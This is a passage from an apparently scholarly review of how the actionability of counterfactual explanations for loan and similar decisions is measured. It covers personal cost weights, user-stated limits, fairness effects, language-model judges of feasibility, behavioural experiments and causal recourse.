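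In simulations with up to 20 features, the method recovered the strengths that Rawal and Lakkaraju had set. But they tested it only on choices generated from their own model, so the simulations can't show whether real people choose this way.

### Costs below zero

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Choudhury and colleagues, applies the method to real people and turns the costs into a distance. Weighted proximity multiplies each change by a personal weight:

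$$\text{weighted proximity} = \sum_{i} w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

A higher weight means that the person finds the feature harder to change. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary proximity.

The weights have to be positive, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee that. It determines only the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to all of them changes none of the probabilities. Rawal and Lakkaraju can ignore this because they compare recommendations through the probabilities. But in a distance, a negative weight makes larger changes score better. If the applicant's two strengths are centred on zero, they are 0.69 for the loan and −0.69 for income, and the weights, which have the opposite sign, are −0.69 and 0.69. Counterfactual C, a loan $2,500 smaller, then has a weighted distance of −0.07. Cutting the loan by $10,000 has a distance of −0.28, so it counts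 as even better.

Choudhury and colleagues assume that strengths are normally distributed around zero, take the values of −*β* as costs and "normalize them to add up to 1". Dividing by the sum can't achieve this, because the best estimates of the strengths add up to exactly zero when every feature has the same prior distribution. The researchers must have made the weights usable in some other way but don't explain how.

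The choice of method can change the result. Adding 1 to both costs gives weights of 0.31 for the loan and 1.69 for income. C then has a distance of 0.03 and B ($5,000 more income) has a distance of 0.08, so C ranks higher. Adding 3 instead gives weights of 2.31 and 3.69, and B ranks higher, with a distance of 0.18 to C's 0.23.

Using *e*^−*β* as the weight would be safer, because it is always positive and gives income four times the weight of the loan wherever the zero is. But a ratio of 4 describes how consistently the applicant chooses, which may not match the difference in effort. Someone who finds a smaller loan only slightly easier, but picks it every time, would get a very large ratio. The sizes of the changes could help to distinguish a slight difference in effort from a large one, but the method uses only which features each option changes.

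### Other people's weights and your own

Choudhury and colleagues began with a pilot in which 20 crowd workers each saw 20 rejected loan applications. For each application, the workers chose between two counterfactuals, one with the lower ordinary proximity and one with the lower weighted proximity, using weights the researchers had set. They chose the one with the lower ordinary proximity in about 64% of cases.

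The researchers take the 64% as evidence that proximity is a poor guide to what people want. But they included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the result mainly shows that their own weights were worse than no weights. Proximity may do better on ordinary pairs, where the closer option is often also easier.

The participants' reasons explain why the fixed weights failed. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, which the researchers had not expected. Two others found the loan amount easiest to change, but one put credit score second and the other put it last.

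In the main study, 41 people took part in two video interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they imagined being the applicant in 25 scenarios and chose the counterfactual they would be more willing to act on. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate their personal weights. In the second interview, participants saw 15 new applications, each with one counterfactual chosen by ordinary proximity and another that was closer by their personal weights. They chose the personalized counterfactual 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 preferred the ordinary one in most scenarios.

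This is the best evidence that a metric can learn people's preferences, because it used choices from one interview to predict choices in another. It is less clear how personal the weights need to be. If nearly everyone finds it easier to borrow less than to get a degree, average weights might predict almost as well. In the first interview, the researchers used common weights based on the pilot participants' rankings, and most people chose the option these weights favoured only 40–60% of the time. This suggests that common weights are not enough, but the second interview used different pairs. A direct test would be to predict each person's choices with someone else's weights and measure how far accuracy falls from 80.2%.

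All the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists. A student who imagines earning $42,000 may misjudge how hard it would be to earn $47,000.

### Personal limits

Weights alone imply that people will accept any change if the alternative is bad enough. The interviewers tested this in nine more scenarios by making the preferred option gradually worse. If a participant accepted an income of $5,500 a month instead of $5,000, the interviewer offered $6,000, then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both.

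Many participants gave practical reasons for stopping. One would not accept a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

Rejecting both options is good evidence of a limit. Switching to the other option is weaker evidence, since the participant may only have found it slightly better by then. The interviewers reduced this problem by asking people why they had switched. Repeatedly asking "and would you still accept this?" may also push people to stop somewhere.

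The study found no sign that people prefer round numbers. Participants chose an income such as $5,500 about as often as one such as $5,257.29, and one said they preferred "better numbers" to "nicer looking numbers".

Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP) model. The model first removes every counterfactual that exceeds any of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest weighted proximity.

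If we apply it to the made-up lender and treat age as fixed, B, C and D remain. Suppose the applicant has weights of 4 for income, 1 for the loan and 2 for education, and could raise their income by at most $3,000.

| Counterfactual | Ordinary distance | Weight | Weighted distance | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: $5,000 more income | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | No |
| C: loan $2,500 smaller | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
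| D: one more level of education | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | Yes |

The limit rules out B, which ordinary proximity would have selected, and the model selects C. The weights alone would also have selected C here, but a limit can exclude even the option with the smallest weighted distance. If the applicant needed at least $14,000, C would be ruled out and the model would select D, although its weighted distance is ten times that of C. If the applicant also couldn't study, the model would correctly return nothing.

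Separate limits for each feature can still allow an impossible combination of changes. An applicant may be able to work overtime or study in the evenings, but not both, so a counterfactual that requires $2,000 more income and a higher level of education could satisfy each limit and still be out of reach.

### The 84.4% accuracy

Choudhury and colleagues report that AWP predicts people's choices with 84.4% accuracy. This figure comes from the nine scenarios in which they looked for limits, a total of 369 cases across 41 participants. Both options were within the person's limits in only 32 of these cases, and the participant chose the option with the lower weighted distance in 27 of those 32.

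With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%, and that assumes the cases are independent. The accuracy figure also covers only the second stage. The researchers left out the other 337 cases because at most one option was acceptable, so the weights had nothing to decide. If they classified these cases correctly, limits determined more than 90% of the choices, and the accuracy figure doesn't test how well the model handles those limits.

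The researchers had inferred the limits from these answers, so they couldn't use the same answers to test the limits. The weights are more independent of the answers because they came from the first interview. But the researchers designed the model after seeing the results and used the inferred limits to select the 32 cases. They acknowledge that overfitting may partly explain the accuracy and that the model needs testing on new data.

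They also say that AWP improves on metrics like proximity by 34%, a figure that seems to come from comparing 84.4% with the roughly 63% in the pilot. The pilot had different participants and chose its pairs differently. The comparison would mean more if they had also reported how often ordinary proximity predicted the choice in the 32 cases.

In a fair test, researchers would ask new participants for their limits and weights in one session, then show them acceptable and unacceptable options in another and let them reject both.

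### Asking for constraints in advance

In real applications, Choudhury and colleagues suggest, lenders wouldn't have to infer limits from choices because applicants could simply state them. Budde and colleagues build their method around such statements. They ask before computing any recommendation, so that people don't have to see and reject impossible advice first. They consider three ways of asking:

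- People mark each feature as one they can or can't change.
- They also rank the features they can change by difficulty.
- They give each feature a difficulty score instead of a rank, and mark those they can't change.

A feature that someone can't change is off limits to the search. For the others, the method turns the rank or score *s* into a weight:

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \left(\frac{s - 1}{s_{\max} - 1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

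The easiest feature has *s* = 1 and gets the lowest weight, and the hardest feature the person can still change gets the highest. The exponent *α* determines how the weights rise in between. If the lowest weight is positive, all the weights are, so this formula avoids the problem with negative costs.

The designers still have to choose the weights. Suppose the applicant can change only income and the loan, and says that the loan is easier. If the loan has a weight of 1 and income a weight of 4, the method ranks C above B, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. If the weight on income is 1.5 instead, B's cost falls to 0.075 and the method ranks it above C. Rawal and Lakkaraju pointed out this difficulty with rankings.

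*Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) presents a method that lets users name the features they can change and set a range for each. For example, a loan applicant could say that their income could rise by up to $3,000, and the search would stay within that range. In tests on 50 loan cases, the version that could change three features at once found a feasible counterfactual for 60% of cases with the tightest ranges and 96% with the widest. The researchers set these ranges to between 20% and 100% of each feature's typical spread in the data instead of asking people for them, so the ranges don't show how much a particular applicant could change.

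### What limits do to the other scores

Budde and colleagues measured the effect of personal limits on simulated loan data modelled on German Credit. Applicants could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, but the researchers picked at random which of these each applicant could actually change. The simulation includes causal links, so a higher income also raises savings.

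The first method was an exhaustive search that had access to the true causal equations and accepted only plausible counterfactuals, meaning ones at least as likely in the data as the applicant's original profile. The second was a faster neural network, for which plausibility was a preference, not a requirement.

| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: valid | Neural network: valid | Neural network: plausible |
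|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When only two features could change, the exhaustive search found no recommendation for almost half of the applicants. The neural network still found one for nearly everyone, but about half of its recommendations were profiles less typical than the applicants' original ones.

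These falling scores don't mean that personalisation made the advice worse. Without the limits, a method can give nearly everyone a valid counterfactual, but many people couldn't act on it. An evaluator who compares only validity would prefer the method that ignores what people say about themselves. The comparison is fair only if a recommendation that breaks the recipient's limits counts as a failure for both methods.

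Average cost changed much less. For the exhaustive search, it rose from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of changeable features fell from four to one. But this average covers only people who received a valid recommendation, so it may exclude those who were far from approval, leaving people who needed only small changes. To compare different settings, the researchers also measured cost without personal weights, so the figures don't show how hard people would find the changes.

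Rankings alone had a milder effect. When the neural network took them into account, the share of people advised to change their hardest feature fell from 85% to 3%. Nearly all the recommendations remained valid, but plausibility fell from 89% to 53%. With the exhaustive search, which had to keep its recommendations plausible, 44% of people were still advised to change their hardest feature. If some of them can't change that feature at all, the advice is useless to them, and the validity score doesn't reflect this. A system that asks for rankings should therefore also let people rule features out.

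### Differences between groups

Accounting for what each person can change can also reveal inequalities that ordinary fairness checks miss. Budde and colleagues gave each simulated applicant a race at random, with no effect on income, savings or any other feature. Each applicant could change two features, mostly income and savings in one group and mostly loan amount and duration in the other. They put 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants in the first group.

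Under the assumption that everyone could change all four features, the recommendations did not differ notably between the races. With the limits included, non-white applicants had costlier and less plausible recommendations. Women already had higher costs than men in this dataset, and non-white women were worst off.

The researchers built the inequality into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how large such differences are among real applicants. It does show that a lender could pass a fairness check while giving one group advice that its members can't follow. To find out whether this happens, the lender would need to know people's real limits. Budde and colleagues had no such data and drew all the limits and preferences in their experiments from probability distributions.

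### How many questions people will answer

Choudhury and colleagues needed 25 choices to learn five weights, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just been refused a loan. Other researchers try to ask fewer questions by making each one as informative as possible. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues keep a probability distribution over a person's costs, ask them to choose from a small set of options, and update the distribution after each answer. They report good recommendations after "only a handful of iterations". In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues designed an interface for this approach that lets users express preferences only about the features the algorithm has selected.

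*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites 3 to 10 rounds of questions as the usual ideal. Its method keeps every cost function that fits the person's answers so far, instead of relying on a single estimate. After five simulated answers, its recommendations had a lower cost than those of the comparison methods. Unlike simulated users, real people can get bored or contradict themselves, so they may need more questions.

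The type of question matters as well as the number. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (Koh, Kim and Jo, 2024), 30 people played rejected loan applicants looking for a useful recommendation. Each did two tasks in each of four conditions, in which they could state limits, give features weights, do both or do neither.

Participants were less frustrated when they could state limits, while setting weights went with more mental demand and effort. Yet they rated the recommendations from the two tools about equally actionable. They found a useful recommendation in 91.7% of tasks with limits, 90% with weights and 95% with both, so the highest and lowest rates differ by only three tasks out of 60. They used the weights much less when they could also state limits.

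This suggests asking for limits first and adding questions about difficulty only if several options remain. Most of the participants were young men judging someone else's profile, and real applicants may find it harder to work out their own limits than the participants did to invent them.

It is also possible to ask nothing. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate many plausible cost functions and look for a set of recommendations *S* that minimises

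$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\min_{s \in S} C(s)\right]$$

This is the cost of the lowest-cost recommendation in the set, averaged over the cost functions *C*. Suppose half of all applicants would find B easy (a cost of 1) and C hard (a cost of 9), and the other half the reverse. Offering only B or only C has an average cost of 5, while offering both has an average cost of 1, because each person can pick the one they find easy. The method doesn't require asking people questions, but it works only if the generated cost functions resemble those of real applicants. Offering both doesn't help someone who can do neither.

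### Preferences that change

A learned cost function may also go out of date while the person is still answering questions. Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, give the example of someone who says they would rather raise their income than their credit score. A system that follows this literally might recommend raising income from 100 to 150 and leaving the credit score at 20. The person might well have preferred an income of 110 and a credit score of 25 if they had seen that option.

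Kancheti and colleagues therefore ask people at most 30 questions, each a choice between complete counterfactuals, and generate new counterfactuals from the answers. They contrast this with an earlier method that requires more than 300 numerical ratings. But they tested their own method only on simulated users, so the experiments don't show that real preferences shift the way the example describes.

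If preferences do shift, the person may have learned which changes improve the model's decision, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake. It would make sense to let people revise their answers after seeing the recommendations, and to give their later choices more weight. Preferences about specific amounts are also more useful than preferences about features in general. The applicant may prefer getting a raise to taking a smaller loan when the raise is $1,000, but prefer the smaller loan when the raise is $10,000.

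### Preferences shaped by disadvantage

Personal weights, like difficulty estimates learned from past changes, can lead a method to advise men to earn more and women to borrow less. A woman whose employer has repeatedly refused her a raise will probably say that her income is hard to change, so the unequal advice appears to be her own choice.

Ignoring her answer would be no better, because she would get advice she can't follow and might be blamed for not following it. A recommendation should respect her limits, but the evaluation should also report how often women and men rule out a raise, so their personal weights don't hide the difference. Budde and colleagues suggest combining recourse with help from governments or other institutions for people with no workable option.

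Such help would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits, as the researchers acknowledge. Without it, the researchers see little reason for people to lie, since false answers lead to unsuitable advice. But they may underestimate how wary applicants are of the organisation asking. Someone who tells a lender that they could never earn more may fear that the lender will use this against them the next time they apply.

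### Scores that people don't share

Personal weights show which changes a person finds harder than other changes, but not how hard that person finds them compared with someone else. If one applicant finds every change four times as hard as another applicant does, they still make the same choices, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same weights, and C has the same weighted distance for both.

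Making the weights add up to 1 can also create false differences between people. For the applicant with weights of 4, 1 and 2, the loan's share is 1/7, so C has a distance of 0.014. Another applicant might find income and the loan exactly as hard to change as the first does, but education ten times as hard. Their weights are 4, 1 and 20, so the loan's share is 1/25 and C has a distance of 0.004. Borrowing less looks much easier for the second applicant only because studying is harder for them.

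An average of personal distances is therefore a poor way to compare groups or methods. To compare methods, evaluators can instead count the people for whom each method's recommendation has the lower weighted distance, since rescaling a person's weights doesn't change which distance is lower. The count doesn't show how much better one method is than the other.

For groups, limits are more useful than weights. The share of applicants with at least one valid option within their own limits has the same meaning for everyone, as long as they all answer for the same period, such as the next six months. To compare effort as well, evaluators could ask how many hours a week or how much money the change would take, since these amounts don't depend on a personal scale. Even these aren't perfectly comparable, because five hours a week are harder to spare for someone who already has two jobs.

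## Can a language model predict what people will find feasible?

Questionnaires and personal cost functions both require people to answer questions. To avoid this, Domnich and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings with a language model.

Their model takes an instruction that explains what a counterfactual is and defines one criterion, such as feasibility, followed by a scenario and its counterfactual. It outputs "low", "medium" or "high". The correct answer is the average rating from the 196 participants in CounterEval, where 1 and 2 count as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. Pairing each of the 30 scenarios with each of the eight criteria gives 240 items.

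### Scenarios the model has seen

Domnich and colleagues tested the models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on 80% of the items. They held back the other 20% for testing and chose it in two ways. When they split by criterion, they held back six items per criterion, so a scenario's feasibility rating could be in the test while its other ratings were in the training data. When they split by scenario, they held back all eight ratings of six scenarios.

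| Model and criterion | Split by criterion: before tuning | After | Split by scenario: before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all criteria | 63% | – | 58% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all criteria | 52% | 85% | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B, all criteria | 57% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B, feasibility only | 79% | 96% | 54% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B, trust only | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The overall figures include some easy criteria. On understandability, for example, no scenario had an average rating below 3.92, so "low" was never the correct answer, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B got every item right. On unseen scenarios, the model did worst on feasibility and trust (the belief that the change would work), which are the criteria closest to actionability.

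A developer would use the judge on new counterfactuals, so the split by scenario is the relevant test. In the split by criterion, a model that has learned that a scenario scored low on satisfaction and consistency could predict a low feasibility score without assessing the proposed change, because the ratings are correlated.

But the shortcut can't explain most of the gap between 96% and 67%. Before fine-tuning, when the model had seen none of the ratings, its accuracy on feasibility was already 79% in the first test and 54% in the second. The six scenarios in the second test must have been harder for it. Fine-tuning then added 17 points in the first test and 13 in the second. The shortcut may still have helped, since fine-tuning removed most of the model's errors in the first test but less than a third in the second.

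Six scenarios are too few to measure a judge's accuracy, since accuracy on two sets of six can differ by 25 points before any training. An accuracy of 67% means four correct answers out of six, which has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 96%, so the judge could be worse than random guessing (33%) or nearly perfect. Domnich and colleagues averaged over four runs, but repeating the same six questions doesn't add scenarios. They also hand-picked the six from scenarios they had designed to do well or badly on a particular criterion, and less clear-cut counterfactuals might be harder to judge.

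More encouragingly, Llama 3 70B never confused "low" and "high" in either test after fine-tuning. Such a model might reliably spot terrible advice, but it would be less useful for comparing decent methods because the categories are so wide. If the cut-offs are 2.5 and 4.5, average ratings of 2.6 and 4.4 both count as medium.

### Imitating four people

Domnich and colleagues also tried to predict individual participants' ratings. They grouped participants with similar answers, picked one person at random from each of the four largest groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on each person's ratings. Accuracy over all criteria rose to between 87% and 90% for three of these people, but only from 58% to 66% for the fourth.

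These tests used the split by criterion, so the model had already seen how the same person rated other aspects of the same scenarios. Training used about 192 ratings per person, whereas Choudhury and colleagues learned personal weights from 25 choices. The ratings are also about imaginary people, not what the participants could do themselves.

### Replacing the participants of a study

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues used language models in place of human participants to repeat part of an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, which compared counterfactual and causal explanations. An app judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving or, in a less familiar version, whether a chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output in new cases, and stated their confidence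 in their predictions.

The original experiment tested the effects of familiarity, type of explanation and their interaction on each of the three tasks, which gave nine statistical results. The best two of seven models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of them. The models matched people best on predictions and worst on confidence. Llama 3 8B matched people more often than the larger Llama 3 70B.

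Six matches out of nine is weak evidence. If each match were a coin toss, one model would get at least six about 25% of the time, and at least one of seven models would do so about 87% of the time. This comparison is rough because the nine results are related and a match also depended on the direction of the differences. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data, and they did not ask about feasibility.

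*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes another weakness of simulated participants. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups similar. But a language model given the same description of a person in two conditions may fill in the missing details differently. If the advice is to earn more, it might respond as an applicant with good career prospects, and if the advice is to borrow less, as one who doesn't need much money. The two ratings would then differ partly because the simulated applicants differ. Researchers can reduce this problem by specifying more of the person's circumstances in advance.

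### Newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are much less capable than current models, which would probably predict the CounterEval ratings better without fine-tuning. Several studies from 2026 use newer models as judges, but none compares the models' answers with people's ratings of whether a recipient could carry out a change. It therefore isn't known how well current models predict feasibility.

The most relevant study, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), concerns whether advice would work. Arunkumar looked at explanations of decisions that follow written rules, such as who qualifies for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentions only the assets is correct, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, the agency will refuse again.

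Three judges each received the rules and rated 2,800 explanations. A program checked whether changing the facts mentioned in each explanation could reverse the decision. The table shows how likely a judge was to rate an explanation that passed this check higher than one that failed. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

| Judge | Rating of whether acting on the explanation would work | Rating of whether the reasons are correct |
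|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The choice of question therefore matters as much as the choice of model, since even the best judge would have missed most of the useless explanations if asked only whether the reasons were correct. The results look much better than the 50% for trust in CounterEval, but Arunkumar's judges could work out the answer from the rules, while Llama 3 had to predict what people believed about a model whose rules it did not have. A judge may also recognize that selling the home would help without knowing whether the family could sell it.

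Wang and colleagues had three people and three language models from 2025 rate rewritten news articles, using the feasibility statement from CounterEval. The models' agreement with each other on feasibility was 0.40, compared with 0.87 for the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models also ranked the two weaker methods in the opposite order from the people. However, the people were given an example that the models were not, in which a sentence about Apple winning the World Cup deserves a low rating. The example also shows that "feasible" meant that the text described a realistic event, which has little to do with recourse.

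Kenny and colleagues came closer to the right question by asking models how willing they would be to carry out loan plans, but they had no human ratings of the same plans.

### Typical and personal obstacles

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about ordinary life, so they can probably judge whether people in general could make a change. They may rate a degree as taking years and a birthplace as impossible to change, even if the designers forgot to write rules for these. But a model would probably rate the made-up applicant's smaller loan as highly feasible unless the prompt included the fact that $12,500 isn't enough for the van.

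Once the applicant has stated this limit, though, a simple rule can exclude the smaller loan without a language model. A model is more useful when people describe their situation in their own words. If an applicant writes that they look after their mother every evening, the model could infer that evening classes are unrealistic, although the applicant never mentioned education. The applicant should be able to correct this inference, because a sister might be able to take over twice a week.

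Predicting an average also hides disagreement. If half of the participants rate a change 1 and the other half rate it 6, the average is 3.5, so the correct answer is "medium" even though no participant gave a medium rating. A judge trained to predict what share of people would give each rating would be more informative.

Asking several models doesn't solve this, because the models may agree with each other even when people disagree. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. People disagreed much more than the models did, even about explanations the models had rated consistently.

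### Explanations that please the judge

Domnich and colleagues warn that developers who optimise explanations for the judge may end up with ones that the model rates highly instead of ones that help people. In the film study, both people and models gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to ones that were harder to read. The link with difficulty was stronger for the models (a correlation of −0.53 between rating and reading ease, compared with −0.31 for people). A lender that kept rewriting its letters to raise the judge's score might therefore send applicants long, dense ones.

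People in that study also gave their highest ratings to explanations that a language model had written without information about the user's viewing history or how the system worked. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect false content, and recommend checking the facts separately. A validity check does part of this fact-checking for a counterfactual.

Even an accurate judge can fail when a method searches for counterfactuals that the judge will approve. Suppose an applicant has no feasible option, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of infeasible counterfactuals. If the method generates 20 candidates and keeps any that the judge approves, it will keep at least one infeasible counterfactual 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the errors are independent). Developers should therefore also test the judge on the counterfactuals that such a search selects.

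### Reasonable uses and the checks they need

A judge could reject obviously impossible advice, compare early versions of a method, or help researchers choose which counterfactuals to show to people. The judge's mistakes matter less at this stage because people will still rate the final version. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using models to improve a design before asking busy experts, such as doctors, to evaluate it. But a lender shouldn't use a judge's ratings as evidence that its applicants can follow the advice.

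Even for these limited uses, developers need to compare the judge's ratings with people's on new scenarios about the same kind of decision. If the judge is right about 80 of 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Developers should report feasibility separately from other criteria, and count how often the judge rates advice as feasible when people consider it impossible. They should also check whether the judge does better than always giving the most common answer, or than a simple list of immutable features, because otherwise they don't need a language model. They need to repeat the comparison whenever they replace the judge or use it for a different kind of decision.

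Another test is to add a fact about the applicant to the prompt and check whether only the relevant ratings change. If the fact is that the applicant needs the full $15,000, the rating for the smaller loan should fall and the rating for a higher income should stay the same.

If the judge is supposed to predict what recipients can do, its predictions have to be compared with recipients' own ratings. A judge that saw only the application forms from the invented survey would probably call the smaller loan feasible for all 100 applicants, although only 45 of them said it would be enough.

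## Do people act on the advice, and does acting work?

Even recipients' own ratings are only predictions. An applicant who says they could and would earn $5,000 more may never ask for extra shifts, or may ask and be refused. They may also reach $45,000 and find that the lender now uses a different model. Behavioural actionability is whether people who receive an explanation carry out the change and obtain the new decision. The share of people who get there by following the advice is

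$$P(\text{acts}) \times P(\text{reaches the values} \mid \text{acts}) \times P(\text{new decision} \mid \text{reaches the values})$$

If half of the applicants act on the advice, half of those reach the target income, and the lender approves 80% of those, the advice works for 20% of applicants. Ratings don't measure any of these three probabilities. Singh and colleagues, for example, describe the results of their seven-question tool as perceived actionability because their participants had no chance to act on the advice.

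### From saying to doing

No published field trial seems to have given people counterfactual advice about a real loan, job, course or treatment and then recorded what they did. Theoretical work often relies instead on assumptions about how people will respond. For example, *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) works out which explanations a decision-maker should offer if everyone responds in their own best interest.

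*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 psychology experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. The effect on behaviour was smaller when people had little control over it, as they often do over their income. If recourse is similar, a letter that makes applicants much more willing to act will have a smaller effect on what they do. In the car-loan study by Tominaga and colleagues, even stated willingness was low.

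The best available substitute for a field trial is a computer game called the Alien Zoo. In each of 12 rounds, players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a hidden model determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, players see a summary of their last two choices. Some also see counterfactuals, which show what choices would have given a better result. The best players earn a bonus.

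*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) reports two experiments that compared counterfactuals with the summary alone. In the first, growth depended on three plants, and the analysis covered 39 people. Players who saw counterfactuals learned to enlarge their packs, while nobody in the other group finished with more than the minimum of two aliens. In the second, with 43 people, growth depended on two plants. Some players now succeeded without counterfactuals, but those who had them did better from the fifth round on. In both experiments, players with counterfactuals also rated their feedback as more helpful and usable.

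Ratings don't always reflect differences in performance, however. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used the same game to compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones taken from the training data. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74. They expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the group given the closest ones ended up with larger packs. Yet the two groups gave almost the same ratings for helpfulness (3.70 and 3.64) and usability (3.78 and 3.61).

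That difference is less certain than it looks. Kuhl and colleagues report significant gaps in rounds 11 and 12, but the test statistics for the two rounds seem to be swapped. They also describe correcting for multiple comparisons, yet the p-value for round 11 (0.012) matches an uncorrected test. Only the gap in the last round would clearly remain significant after correction. They excluded 16 people from the plausible group and 10 from the other, a few of them for repeating the same choice without improving, a criterion that partly measures performance.

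The internship experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people liked and what helped them.

These tasks show that people can use counterfactuals to make better choices. They don't show whether an applicant would give up their weekends to get a loan, because choosing another leaf takes one click and always succeeds. Measuring only whether people follow advice can also make an unhelpful explanation look successful. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a study in which counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge of the domain, but people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

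### From doing to reaching the target

Someone who acts on the advice may still not reach the state described in the counterfactual, because an action can change other features too. If the made-up applicant studies for two years to reach counterfactual D, whether they are then approved depends on what happens to their income.

| Situation | Income | Education | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
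| D as stated | $40,000 | 3 | 30 | 100 |
| Two years of full-time study, with less paid work | $30,000 | 3 | 32 | 95 |
| Two years of study, then a better job | $48,000 | 3 | 32 | 113 |
| Two years without any change | $40,000 | 2 | 32 | 100 |

If the applicant reapplies while their income is still $30,000, the lender will refuse again, although it would have approved them if they had simply waited. The degree helps only if their income is at least $35,000 when they reapply. Counterfactual D omits this information, and a rule that education may only increase would not reveal the problem.

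Causal recourse tries to include such side effects. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest state with a search for the cheapest action:

$$\min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^{A}) \neq h(x)$$

Here *x^A* is the person's situation after the action *A* and all its consequences. To calculate it, the method needs a causal model, which specifies how each feature depends on others. A feature that the person acts on directly takes its new value. Every other feature becomes

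$$x_i^{A} = x_i + f_i(\text{new values of its causes}) - f_i(\text{old values of its causes})$$

where *fᵢ* describes how the causes affect feature *i*. The person keeps whatever made them differ from the average before. Someone who saves more than most people with their salary, for example, will still do so after a raise.

In their example, a lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000 instead of $25,000. By the researchers' cost function, this raise takes about half the effort of saving the extra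 $5,000 directly.

Side effects can also make advice fail. If a counterfactual recommends a greater elevation, a farm team might move its rice to higher ground, but higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the state it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

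They also compared the two approaches for 50 people in the German Credit data whom their models had classed as risks. Acting on the nearest counterfactual would have taken on average 39% more effort than the causal recommendation with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal recommendation could not have done worse, because the researchers searched for the action that took the least effort under the same causal equations they used to score both approaches. They had estimated those equations from data on different people at one point in time, not by observing what happened when someone acted.

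A causal model also has to distinguish between ways of changing the same feature. Budde and colleagues note that one person can increase their savings by selling possessions, while another can do so only by earning more. The first person can act directly on advice to save $5,000, but the second needs advice about income.

### Advice that takes too long

The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* criticises causal recourse for treating all consequences as immediate. Suppose college improves someone's skills, which in turn raise their salary. If college has a strong enough effect, the method will recommend it over a short training course, even to someone who needs the money soon. The thesis therefore adds a term for time:

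$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of the change} + \lambda \times \text{time until it takes effect}$$

A higher *λ* gives waiting time more weight, which may suit someone close to retirement. The recipient can instead set a maximum time, and the method excludes anything that would take longer.

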